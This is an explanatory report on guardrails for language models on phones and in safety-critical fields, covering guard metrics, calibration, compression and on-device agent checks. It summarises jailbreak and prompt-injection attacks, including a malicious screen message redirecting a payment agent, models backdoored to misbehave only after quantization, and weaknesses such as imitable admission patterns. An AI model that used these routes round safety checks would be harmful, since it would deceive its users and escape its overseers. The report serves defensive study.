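# LLM guardrails under tight compute and time limits and in safety-critical fields

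## How guardrails work and what limited hardware and high stakes change

A large language model (LLM) generates text one token, or word fragment, at a time, and some of that text can do harm. A guardrail is a check, separate from the model's training, that screens the model's input, its output, or the actions it is about to take through other software. It can block the item, change it, or escalate it to a person or a stronger system. *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) defines a guardrail more formally as an algorithm that takes in a set of objects, such as an LLM's input and output, and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk. The main model is the LLM that does the user's task and that the guardrail protects.

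Developers designed most guardrails for general chat on servers with ample computing power. Phones have much less computing power, and a robot may have only milliseconds for a check. In medicine or law, a harmful answer can look ordinary to someone outside the field.

### One request from input to action

Suppose a patient asks a clinic's chat assistant, "My chest feels tight. Should I double my blood pressure tablets?" An input check first looks for misuse, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), finds none, and passes the question to the main model. The main model drafts a reply, and an output check screens the draft, often together with the question, before the patient sees anything. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of guardrails against jailbreaks, adds a position between these two, where a check runs during generation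 and works on the model's internal state instead of its text.

If the output check finds a problem, the simplest action is to block the draft and send a stock refusal instead. The system can also show a warning or repair the draft. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a medical assistant that uses repair because it must leave individual medical advice to a physician. A second LLM screens every reply for such advice and rewrites the reply if it finds any, with at most three attempts per turn to keep the delay acceptable. For the patient with the tight chest, a handover to a clinician would be better than a stock refusal, since the symptom may be an emergency. Designers also have to choose whether the system lets everything through (fails open) or nothing through (fails closed) when the check itself crashes or times out.

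Many LLMs now work as agents, calling other software ("tools") to search, send or delete things. Microsoft's *guardrails overview*, the documentation for its Foundry platform, lists four points where checks can run: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. Each check covers only the points the developer selects, so a violence check on input and output alone does not scan the agent's tool calls.

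### Kinds of check, and the model's own refusals

The guardrails that need the least compute are fixed rules, such as keyword lists or patterns that match phone numbers and e-mail addresses. Anyone can see why a rule fired, but a rule misses whatever its writer did not foresee.

A guard model is a separate model that developers train to label text or actions as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, classifies the request and the answer by categories of harm that the developer can define. Its first version has about 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, which are the usual measure of its size. Meta's Prompt Guard has 86 million. Some guard models write out a chain of reasoning before the verdict, which makes them slower. Frameworks can also combine several techniques. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails turns a request into a list of numbers, finds the stored examples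 nearest to it, and follows the dialogue script attached to them. According to Dong and colleagues, one exchange can involve three LLM calls, which identify the user's intent, choose the next step and write the message.

A probe is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the simplest form. For each of the n tokens in a request, a middle layer of the main model produces a vector x. The probe multiplies each vector by a learned weight vector w and averages the results:

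score = (1/n) Σ w · x

The main model computes the vectors anyway, so the only extra computation is this small sum. But the method needs the model's activations, which developers usually cannot see when they use the model through a remote interface.

Action checks examine what an agent is about to do. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that deletes e-mails without permission may never produce a harmful sentence, so a filter for harmful content would miss the deletion.

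The main model's trained refusals are a separate layer of protection from guardrails. Developers instil them during training, for instance by rewarding the model for declining dangerous requests, so the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists them under model training and detection tools under deployment. Kramár and colleagues consider refusal training too easy to break to suffice alone. The two layers block many of the same attacks, so a guard's own score is a poor measure of how much protection it adds. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, nine jailbreak methods succeeded 23.7% of the time on average against Llama-3-8B-Instruct with no guardrail. Llama Guard, checking requests, let 70.4% of the attacks through but lowered the success rate by only one percentage point, to 22.7%, because the main model refused most of what got past. GuardReasoner, a reasoning guard, let 28.0%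 through and lowered the success rate to 13.5%. The strongest attack, which unfolds over several turns of conversation, succeeded 91% of the time without any guardrail and more than 90% of the time with most of them.

Engineers call such layering defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as multiple layers of independent safeguards. Independence is the difficult requirement, and it matters because two layers that miss the same attacks protect little better than one.

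### Counting a guard's errors

The following invented counts show how one guard might sort 1,000 requests.

| | Guard flags | Guard passes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsafe requests | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe requests | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of truly unsafe cases that the guard flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe cases that it wrongly flags, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly unsafe, 80 of 125, or 64%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or 71%. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the guard labels correctly. It is 93.5% here, only slightly above the 90% that a guard would score if it never flagged anything. Over-refusal occurs when a false alarm blocks a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful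 one.

When the share of unsafe requests changes but the cases themselves stay similar, precision and F1 change while recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. Suppose 1 request in 100 is unsafe, instead of 1 in 10. Out of 10,000 requests, the same guard still catches 80 of the 100 unsafe ones, but it now raises 495 false alarms. Precision falls to 14% and F1 to 24%. Real traffic usually has a much smaller share of unsafe requests than a test set does, so a published F1 score is a poor guide to how many false alarms a deployment will produce.

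Most guards score each case and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. A better guard catches more harm at the same false-alarm rate. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model able to produce any finite string, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permissible one only if an algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. For some policies no such algorithm exists, so no guard can avoid all errors. The proof does not establish how often errors occur in practice, which a hospital or phone maker would want to know.

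The threshold is useful only if the scores are spread out. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from a guard that reasons step by step about text and images were zero or one, leaving almost none in between for a threshold to separate. When limited to a false-positive rate of 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

Calibration is how closely a guard's stated probabilities match the frequencies observed. If a model is 80% confident across many decisions, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) puts it, roughly 80% of them should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the N predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin b, and weights it by the number of predictions n in the bin:

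ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

A guard that is 95% confident every time and right 85% of the time has an ECE of 10%.

A guard model can classify well and still be poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that guards tended to be overconfident. WildGuard, an open model, was one of the better calibrated, but its average expected calibration error (ECE) was still above 10%. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), WildGuard and the newer Qwen3Guard were among the strongest classifiers tested, but their confidence estimates were less reliable than those of the paper's own guard, which had an ECE of 8.75%.

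This matters most for a cascade, in which a check that needs little compute decides the clear cases and sends the rest to one that needs more. The first check has two thresholds. It allows everything that scores below the lower one, flags everything above the upper one and sends the rest to the second check. If the first check is wrong with high confidence, the second never receives the case. If its confidence is needlessly low, the second receives nearly everything. In a test of deferral in *UniGuard* (2026), a guard with calibration training decided about three-quarters of the cases itself and deferred the rest, while the version without that training decided about two-fifths.

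### Three pressures

The most obvious limits on a small device are memory and computation. A guard model has to fit in memory alongside the main model, and its weights alone can take up a large part of a phone's memory. Even on servers, Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring every exchange with a comparably capable LLM could double the cost.

Latency is the delay that the check adds, and the latency budget is the longest such delay an application can accept. Wang and colleagues measure latency as the response time with the guardrail minus the response time without it. Most of their guardrails added no more than half a second, but they ran on Nvidia H800 data-centre chips. The design of the guard can matter more than the chip. In Na's tests on a single workstation-class graphics processor, a 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard took about 10 seconds per verdict, while a 2-billion-parameter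 guard that produces its verdict in a single pass took 68 milliseconds. A robot that must act within one control step often has no time for a guard to reason.

What counts as harm, and how serious an error is, can also differ between a specialist field and general chat. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the request is about hiding risk, but a general guard does not flag it. For the medical assistant described earlier, even correct advice that a general chatbot might give freely is a violation because no physician has approved it.

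### What "safety-critical" means

Engineers use "safety-critical" more narrowly than writers on AI often do. IEEE's explainer *Safety Critical* applies the term to systems whose failure could directly cause death, serious injury, significant property damage or major environmental harm. In a car, the anti-lock brake controller is safety-critical but the entertainment system is not. Finance and law are high-stakes in a looser sense, because a bad answer can make someone lose their savings or their case but does not directly injure anyone. Only some medical uses clearly meet the engineering definition. Software that runs a life-sustaining device does, whereas a chatbot's bad advice causes harm only once someone acts on it.

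A guardrail can itself be safety-critical software. NASA's definition includes software that controls or mitigates a hazard, as a check between an LLM and a robot arm does. IEC 61508, the international standard from which most sector rules derive, sets four levels of reliability for safety functions. The lowest level allows a dangerous failure in 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 of the cases where the function has to act, and the highest allows 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. The guard in the invented table has 80% recall, so it misses 1 unsafe case in 5. That is not a bad result for a guard model, but it would not reach even the lowest level. The comparison is rough, because a miss leads to harm only if every other safeguard fails too.

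### Why the pressures compound

Shrinking a guard to fit a device tends to reduce its knowledge of the field. Mo and colleagues tested guards on GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 cases that people and LLMs labelled under 15 categories of harm. Before further training, the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 labelled 45% of the test cases correctly, and the 8-billion version 70%. After further training on data from the same sources, they scored 87.6% and 88.2%. So training can almost entirely make up for a guard's smaller size, at least on cases like those in the training data. Larger guards are also not always more accurate. Without further training, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's ShieldGemma did worse than the 2-billion one.

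The retrained 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard did worse on unfamiliar cases. Its F1 score fell from 90% to 66% on two sources that Mo and colleagues kept out of training. Part of that fall is because unsafe cases were rarer in the new sources. Accuracy dropped only from 88% to 85%, and the F1 and accuracy figures together imply that at most about 30% of the new cases were unsafe, compared with more than half of the old ones. Mo and colleagues did not run this test on any single guard below 4 billion parameters, the size a phone would need. *Fence* (2026) gives some reason for optimism, because its small guards, trained for particular financial applications, beat LLM-based guardrails on accuracy and cost. But the tasks were spotting off-topic questions and prompt injection (instructions that someone slips into the input to hijack the model), and neither requires much understanding of financial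 harm.

A faster guard tends to have less context to judge from. When Wang and colleagues tested WildGuard on harmless requests that look toxic, it raised false alarms more than 10% of the time when given the request alone, and less than 5% of the time when also given the main model's answer. But it had to wait for the main model to write that answer. Giving a guard extra time to reason helps less reliably. The single-pass guard that Na built slightly outscored the reasoning guard on answers (F1 of 77.3% against 76.6%) but trailed it on requests (75.9% against 78.7%), mostly on images. A fast guard seems to lose more accuracy from not seeing the answer than from skipping the reasoning.

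A cascade is the natural compromise, but high stakes and short deadlines call for opposite settings. *SafeLens* (2026), a video guard with a fast stage and a slow one, suggests letting the fast stage decide alone when its confidence is at least 90%. It suggests a lower threshold where delay matters most and a higher one where safety does, which leaves no obvious setting for a surgical robot that needs both speed and safety. A guard can instead hand the case to a person, but the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) considers human review impractical when decisions come too fast to slow down or when the reviewer lacks knowledge of the field. A guard running on a phone without a connection also can't send the case to a reviewer.

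## Making a guard model small enough for a device

To estimate the memory that a model's weights need, multiply the number of parameters by the number of bits that store each one, and divide by eight to get bytes:

memory for weights = parameters × bits per weight / 8

One billion parameters take about 2 GB at 16 bits each, a common precision on servers, and 0.5 GB at 4 bits. The first Llama Guard has about 7 billion parameters, so it would need about 14 GB at 16 bits and 3.5 GB at 4 bits.

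A guard model has to share the device's memory with the main model. A main model with 3 billion parameters takes 1.5 GB at 4 bits, and both models need working memory for the text they process. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes memory as the main bottleneck on many phones, because the operating system can throttle an app that uses a lot of it. In practice, this limits guards to about 2 billion parameters.

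### Compressing Llama Guard

Meta's Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, released in 2024, is a good first example because Fedorov and colleagues published the model's size after each step in shrinking it. They began with Llama 3.2 1B, the general model Meta also used to make the ordinary Llama Guard 3-1B.

| Step | Size afterwards |
|---|---:|
| Original model, 16 bits per weight | 2.8 GB |
| Remove layers and neurons | 2.1 GB |
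| Store most weights in 4 bits | 0.9 GB |
| Store the input vocabulary in 4 bits | 0.5 GB |
| Cut the output vocabulary to 20 tokens | 0.4 GB |

(The original has 1.5 billion parameters on a phone, which the formula puts at 3.0 GB. The sizes in the table seem to use the binary gigabyte, which is 7% larger.)

Pruning removes the parts of a network that contribute least. To find them, Fedorov and colleagues ran the model on training data and compared the vector that enters each layer with the vector that leaves it. If the two point in nearly the same direction, the layer changes little and can be removed. They cut 4 of the 16 layers this way. In each remaining layer, they ranked neurons by their average squared activation and kept 6,400 of 8,192.

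Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. The method here divides the weights into groups of 256 and gives each group a scale s, which is the largest absolute weight in the group divided by 7.5. Each weight w then becomes

Q(w) = s × clip(round(w / s), −8, 7)

where "clip" limits the rounded number to the 16 whole numbers from −8 to 7, which is as many as 4 bits can represent. If the largest weight in a group is 0.75, the scale is 0.1, and a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Fedorov and colleagues applied this rounding during fine-tuning as well, so that the model could learn to compensate for the errors.

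The last size reduction works only for a guard model. A general model chooses each output token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, but Llama Guard writes only "safe", "unsafe", the category numbers and a few separators. Keeping only the output weights for those 20 tokens saved 131 MB without reducing accuracy.

Distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". The probabilities carry more information than a plain label because they also show how confident the teacher was. Distilling from an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard gave the compressed guard an F1 score 1.3 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning did.

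On Meta's internal English test, the compressed guard had an F1 score of 90.4% and a false-positive rate of 8.4%. The uncompressed 1-billion-parameter guard had an F1 of 89.9% and a false-positive rate of 9.0%, compared with 93.9% and 4.0% for the 8-billion-parameter guard. Compression therefore caused no measurable loss of performance in English, but using the smaller model roughly doubled the false-positive rate. The comparison slightly understates the effect of compression, because the compressed guard was trained with distillation and the uncompressed 1-billion-parameter guard apparently was not.

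The compressed guard's results look worse in the other languages, which a developer who tested only in English would miss. Compared with the uncompressed guard, its F1 rose in three of eight languages, stayed the same in one and fell in four, with the largest drop in French, from 93.9% to 87.3%. Its false-positive rate rose in six and fell in none, and in German it more than doubled, from 6.0% to 13.5%. These figures don't support Fedorov and colleagues' report of better results than the uncompressed guard in five of the eight.

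On a Motorola Razr phone, using only the CPU, the guard took up to 2.5 seconds to produce its first token and then generated at least 30 tokens per second. Since "safe" takes only a token or two, nearly all of the delay comes from reading the conversation. A delay of this length is tolerable before a chat reply.

### Labelling in a single pass

Llama Guard is a text generator used as a classifier. It processes text from left to right and generates its verdict one token at a time. An encoder processes the whole text at once, so its representation of each word reflects the words on both sides, and it outputs scores instead of text.

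*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model small enough for a device, with about 300 million parameters. Its input lists the possible labels, each preceded by a special marker, followed by the text to check. After one pass through the network, the vector at each marker combines information about that label and the text, and a small classifier turns the vector into a score. The same pass can score "safe" and "unsafe", 14 categories of harm and 11 types of jailbreak. Zaratiana and colleagues recommend counting a text as unsafe if the model assigns it either the general "unsafe" label or any category of harm. They left the jailbreak labels out of this rule because their benefit did not justify the extra false alarms.

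On an Nvidia A100 server chip, GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds to check a text of 64 tokens, against 426 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. Much of that gap comes from the time Qwen3Guard spends generating its answer. ShieldGemma, which has 27 billion parameters but answers with a single word, took only 85 milliseconds. *GLiNER Guard* (2026), which describes a separate family of encoder guards, reports a similar gain on the same chip, 19 milliseconds per request against 744 for WildGuard.

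GLiGuard's average F1 on requests was 87.7%, within two points of the best of six guards with 7 to 27 billion parameters. On answers, it averaged 82.7%, second to Qwen3Guard's 84.1%. That ranking depends on one of the four tests, SafeRLHF, where GLiGuard scored 84.5% and no other guard exceeded 70.5%. Without SafeRLHF, its average is 82.1%, more than six points below both Qwen3Guard and WildGuard.

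Its weakest result on answers was on XSTest, a test of over-refusal, where it scored 74.3% against WildGuard's 94.7%. Zaratiana and colleagues read through its errors and found that it often flagged text because of a single word. For example, it flagged a question about charging people for a newsletter as a crime. It also missed harmful requests inside long fictional stories. Some other apparent errors came from doubtful labels in the tests, such as a request for a hit man labelled safe.

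An encoder can take more memory than a compressed generator. At 16 bits, GLiGuard needs about 0.6 GB, while the compressed Llama Guard needs 0.44 GB. At 4 bits, GLiGuard would need about 0.15 GB, but Zaratiana and colleagues did not test it at 4 bits or on a phone.

In *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025) ran a far smaller encoder on actual phones. The encoder has 15 million parameters, which take only 60 MB even at 32 bits each. It classifies each request by whether the main model should answer it. On three phones released between 2021 and 2024, it took about 135 milliseconds per request on average and up to 480.

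LiteLMGuard's headline accuracy of 94% is actually recall, because the test used 170 harmful instructions, sent as they were and inside two kinds of jailbreak, and no harmless ones. A filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The only evidence on false alarms comes from a held-back part of LiteLMGuard's own dataset, where it wrongly blocked 2.9% of acceptable requests. ChatGPT helped to generate that dataset, so real users' requests may be harder to classify. LiteLMGuard caught every request that used one of the jailbreaks, DeepInception, which wraps the request in nested fictional scenes. Llama Guard 2, with hundreds of times as many parameters, caught at most 4% of them. A filter this small seems good at recognising familiar forms of attack, which is useful, but these results don't show whether it understands harm.

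### When the main model is compressed too

Nakka and colleagues built the filter because the quantized main models they ran on phones gave unsafe answers. Three of the seven models they tested (Phi-2, RedPajama and InternLM-2.5) did so for more than 80% of harmful instructions, without any jailbreak. Adding the filter removed at least 87% of unsafe answers on average across the seven.

They attribute the problem to quantization, but they did not run the same models at full precision, so their test can't rule out other causes. Some small models, for example, may have had little safety training to lose. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) made this comparison for five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 450 harmful medical requests. At full precision, the models refused between 10.2% and 74.9% of the requests. Quantizing to 4 bits lowered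 the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B by 17.8% of its original value, and that of the medical model Meditron-7B from 10.2% to 7.3%. So quantization can weaken refusals, but the choice of model matters much more.

The damage is also hard to notice. Qwen2.5-7B lost less than 2% of its accuracy on medical exam questions but nearly a fifth of its refusals. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) reports that several compressed models kept acceptable quality scores but refused markedly less. But *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression sometimes made a model refuse more.

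An attacker can also cause the damage on purpose. Nakka and colleagues describe Egashira and colleagues' method for preparing a model that behaves well at full precision but badly after quantization. An attacker could publish such a model for phone users to download. A separate guard helps because its judgement of a request doesn't depend on the main model's weights.

### Screening what a phone agent does

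An agent that operates a phone can do harm with an ordinary tap. Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to a number given in a WhatsApp message. The agent reads the number at step 2, selects a different recipient at step 6, perhaps because of a malicious message on the screen, and confirms the payment at step 9. A guard checking the confirmation screen can detect the error only if it has stored the number from step 2.

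*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) presents guards of 1.6 and 2 billion parameters for this task. Before each action, the guard examines the screen, the proposed action and up to three earlier steps. It also keeps notes on what the user authorised, which instructions came from the screen instead of the user, and which operations the agent has completed. The guard rewrites these notes at every step, so they stay short however long the task runs. Training a variant without the notes on authorisation lowered the detection rate from 82.8% to 73.1% and raised the share of legitimate tasks that the guard interrupted from 20.5% to 31.9%.

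Training began with distillation, in which the small models learned to reproduce verdicts and reasons that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had written for 21,605 steps. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good decisions and penalises bad ones, then adjusted when the guard intervenes. The penalty for letting a harmful action through was twice the penalty for blocking too early.

Zhang and colleagues built the test, MobileVeto, with simulated apps in which payments and bookings take effect, so they could check which action did the harm. The test contains 210 sequences with a violation, each paired with a legitimate sequence that performs the same operations with the user's permission. This pairing prevents a guard from scoring well by blocking every payment. Nine of the 32 apps were absent from training.

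The best version of the 2-billion-parameter guard detected and blocked 76.2% of violations and interrupted 15.7% of legitimate tasks. The same model without this training, but with detailed instructions, detected 64.5% of violations and interrupted 75.7% of legitimate tasks. Training therefore reduced false alarms much more than it improved detection. The trained guard's detection rate was almost the same on unfamiliar apps (76.0%) as on familiar ones (76.7%), which is encouraging, although the same team built all the apps.

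The phone measurements used the slightly weaker version from before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues ran it on a Snapdragon 8 Elite, a high-end phone chip, and had it write either a long rationale or a single sentence before each verdict.

| Guard | Detected and blocked | Let through | Legitimate tasks interrupted | Median delay | Peak memory |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, cloud | 95.5% | 3.4% | 7.6% | 5.11 s | n/a |
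| MobileGrail 2B, 8 bits, long | 72.4% | 18.3% | 11.0% | 7.66 s | 3.80 GiB |
| MobileGrail 2B, 4 bits, long | 71.0% | 22.1% | 10.5% | 5.94 s | 3.69 GiB |
| MobileGrail 2B, 8 bits, short | 71.7% | 18.3% | 14.8% | 5.61 s | 3.79 GiB |
| MobileGrail 2B, 4 bits, short | 71.4% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 4.70 s | 3.67 GiB |

(The second and third columns don't add up to 100% because the guard sometimes blocks a harmful action without labelling it unsafe.)

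Quantizing the guard to 4 bits reduced detection only slightly. At 16 bits it detected 71.4% of violations with long reasoning and 72.8% with short reasoning, and the largest loss at 4 bits was 1.4 points, or 4 of 290 violations. With long reasoning, though, the share of violations let through rose by about three points. Shortening the reasoning at 4 bits cut the median delay by about a fifth but raised interruptions from 10.5% to 14.3% of legitimate tasks, or about one in seven, which a user would notice.

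Going from 8 bits to 4 reduced the 2-billion-parameter model's peak memory by only about 0.1 GiB, although the formula at the start of this section gives a saving of about 1 GB. Weights evidently account for only part of the memory used by a guard that also processes screenshots. The 1.6-billion-parameter version needed 1.10 GiB and had a median delay of 5.64 seconds. Before reinforcement learning, however, it detected only 59.3% of violations in the main test and interrupted 24.3% of legitimate tasks.

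Zhang and colleagues describe the phone guard as comparable to Gemini in the cloud. The delay is similar, but the fastest phone version let through 19.0% of violations, compared with 3.4% for Gemini. The phone guard's advantage is that it keeps payments, messages and medical records off a remote server. Both are slow enough that an agent taking 20 steps would spend about a minute and a half waiting for checks.

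In a separate test, the guard ran alongside a live agent on 110 tasks. Fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3, while partly successful ones rose from 12 to 18, because an attack that the guard interrupts halfway counts as partial. The agent also completed 58 tasks instead of 48, because the guard explains each block and the agent can then continue with the user's request. This test used the stronger version of the guard, trained with reinforcement learning, so it does not show how well the compressed phone version would perform.

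### Connecting several checks

A device with room for one small guard may have room for a few even smaller checks. In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) use only existing detectors, arranged around a main model of 4 billion parameters so that each makes one decision: whether to admit the request, how to handle it, whether the system has found documents that support an answer, or whether to release the answer. The system also logs every decision with the rule and evidence behind it, so that a developer can later find where a case went wrong.

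On 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests, the system blocked 88.0% of the harmful ones, compared with 69.0% for the main model's own refusals. It also blocked 10.5% of the harmless ones, compared with 1.5% for the main model.

To test the links between the checks, Zhou and colleagues cut them while keeping every check running. In one experiment, the system recorded the admission check's rejections but ignored them. As expected, the share of harmful requests it stopped fell from 81.5% to 54.0%. In the other, the release check no longer received the documents that the main model had used for its answer. Its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, and the share of answers it blocked rose from 5.5% to 34.0%. Passing on what an earlier step has already found takes little extra computation, and here it prevented most of the false alarms.

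Rejecting harmful requests early also saves computation. On 400 harmful requests, the whole system averaged 297 milliseconds, compared with 2,465 for the main model alone, because most requests never reached the main model. Ordinary users don't benefit, since their requests have to pass every stage. One check before an answer is released has the main model write several more answers to see whether they agree, which would be slow on a phone, though Zhou and colleagues did not test the system on one.

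The admission stage also has a design weakness. It admits any request that matches a list of harmless patterns, whatever its other checks find, so an attacker who knows the patterns could imitate them. The system handled 498 of 600 cases correctly on a broader test that Zhou and colleagues assembled. It did worst on unsafe answers, where it got 84 of 120 right and often failed because the case called for a moral judgement, such as a comparison between ethnic or religious groups.

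### Whether a preserved score carries over to a specialist field

Llama Guard and MobileGrail kept nearly all of their measured accuracy when quantized to 4 bits, at least in English and on everyday apps. A clinic or law firm would need to know whether this holds for its own cases, and has reason to doubt it.

One reason is how pruning works. Fedorov and colleagues ranked neurons by their average activity over the training data. A neuron that responds mainly to drug doses would rarely be active in general chat, so it would rank low and pruning might remove it. A test on general chat would not reveal the loss. This is an inference from the method, and nobody has shown that it happened to Llama Guard.

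Overall accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) reports that a 4-bit image classifier could keep its accuracy while classifying about 17% of cases differently from the original. The changes clustered near the decision boundary, where the original was least confident. If guards behave the same way, quantization would affect borderline requests most, and specialist fields probably have many of those.

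There is little direct evidence from medicine, and it concerns main models rather than guard models. Twagirayezu and Mitra report that at 4 bits, the medical model BioMistral-7B fell from 21.3% to 17.1% on one exam, a relative loss of 19.7%. But the questions had four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the drop is weak evidence of lost knowledge. The loss is more credible for Med42-8B, another medical model, which fell from 61.0% to 56.9% on a different exam. Llama-3.1-8B barely changed on that exam but lost 23% of its score in open-ended medical conversations. Each model graded its own answers in those conversations, so part of the loss may come from the grading. At 8 bits, all five models tested kept almost all of their exam accuracy.

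Compression may not be the main problem, since Llama Guard 3-1B scores poorly on specialised content even before it is compressed. A better compression method would not add the missing knowledge. Fedorov and colleagues recommend more complex systems where defamation, intellectual property or elections are a serious concern, because judging such content can require current facts.

A useful test would be to run the same guard before and after compression on cases labelled by specialists, and count how many verdicts change from safe to unsafe and how many change from unsafe to safe. Neither Fedorov and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues did this for medicine, law or finance. A hospital that wants a 4-bit guard on its tablets should therefore test that exact version on its own cases, and 8 bits is the safer choice if the tablets have enough memory.

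## Using the main model as its own guard

A guard model repeats much of the main model's work, since both process the same conversation. A device can save memory by reusing that work instead of loading a second model. There are three main ways to do this.

| Method | What it adds | Extra computation | Separate verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | A few million weights that switch on for the check | A second pass over the text | Yes |
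| Soft prompt | About 100 learned vectors in front of each request | Processing those vectors | No |
| Probe | A small classifier that reads internal activations | Almost none | Yes |

Like probes, adapters and soft prompts don't work with a model behind a remote interface.

### An adapter that switches on for the check

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model without changing its original weights. It leaves each weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

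W + (α / r) A B

W is an m × n matrix, A is m × r, and B is r × n. Training adjusts only A and B, which together contain far fewer numbers than W because the rank r is small. The constant α scales the change.

*LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard for phones, built at Samsung with this method. The main model chats exactly as before when the adapter is off. Turning the adapter on and replacing the usual output layer with a small classifier lets the same model score a request or an answer for harm. The guard adds about 3 million parameters to Llama 3.2 1B, whereas Llama Guard 3-1B would add a billion. The main saving is in memory, because the adapter changes the model's internal computation and the device therefore has to process the text a second time.

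On held-out examples from BeaverTails, a set of requests and answers labelled by crowdworkers, LoRA-Guard had a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 16%. Llama Guard 3-1B had a recall of 49% and a false-positive rate of 3%. The test favours LoRA-Guard because it was trained on other examples from BeaverTails.

LoRA-Guard did much worse on unfamiliar prompts from OpenAI's moderation dataset, where it flagged 54% of harmful prompts and 52% of harmless ones. Llama Guard 3-1B flagged 80% of harmful prompts and 34% of harmless ones. The two may not have been tested on the same prompts, because the published precision figures imply that about 80% of the prompts were harmful in LoRA-Guard's test but only about 60% in Llama Guard's. Elesedy and colleagues attribute the false alarms to BeaverTails' low bar for calling something unsafe. A developer could train the adapter on other data, but would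 also have to retrain it for every new category of harm.

### Distilling a guard into a soft prompt

*Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues at Qualcomm, 2026) describes how to train soft prompts that make a main model behave as if a guard model were checking it. A soft prompt is a series of learned vectors that the device puts before the user's request. The model processes them like the vectors for ordinary words, although they don't correspond to any words.

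In the two-model system they imitate, a stock refusal replaces any answer that the guard model judges unsafe. Because LLMs choose their words partly at random, the system has some probability p(r | x) of giving each possible response r to a request x. The main model with a soft prompt has its own probabilities, q(r | x), and training tries to bring q close to p. The measure of closeness is the total variation distance:

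D = ½ Σ |p(r | x) − q(r | x)|

The sum is over all possible responses. D is 0 if the two-model system and the copy give each response with the same probability, and 1 if they have no responses in common. If the system refuses a request 90% of the time and the copy refuses it 70% of the time, D is at least 0.2.

Each training step works as follows:

1. The main model, without the soft prompt, answers one of 10,000 prompts from BeaverTails.
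2. The guard model gives a probability α that the answer is safe.
3. Training adjusts the soft prompt to make two responses more likely: the original answer, with weight α, and the stock refusal, with weight 1 − α.

If the guard gives a 95% probability that an answer is unsafe, the step pushes almost entirely towards refusal. The prompts need no labels because the guard classifies the answers. The main model's 4-bit weights never change. Alfarra and colleagues chose 100 vectors because longer soft prompts were safer but needed more computation.

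Their Theorem 3.1 explains the choice of distance. Let φ be any score for a response that lies between −1 and 1. Then

|average of φ under p − average of φ under q| ≤ 2D

If D is 0.05, for example, the share of responses that a given judge considers safe can differ by at most 10 percentage points between the system and its copy.

This guarantee only limits how much the copy can differ from the two-model system, so it doesn't help where the guard model is wrong. It also applies to one request at a time, and D may be much larger for a new kind of request than for the training prompts.

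The bound is also useful only if D is known to be small, and the training loss can't show that it is. Training uses an upper limit on D that compares the copy's probabilities with one sampled answer at a time. Any particular long answer is improbable. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.5%. So for ordinary requests, the upper limit stays close to 1 even if the copy is perfect. The case for soft prompts therefore has to rest on experiments.

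### What the soft prompt costs and gains

Alfarra and colleagues calculated how much computation four main models use per token when processing 512 tokens of text. The table gives this figure for each model, in billions of arithmetic operations, and how much each method adds.

| Main model | Alone | Added by Llama Guard 3-1B | Added by soft prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 1B | 2.15 | 114% | 9% |
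| Qwen2 1.5B | 2.84 | 86% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.55 | 54% | 10% |
| Llama 3 3B | 6.24 | 39% | 9% |

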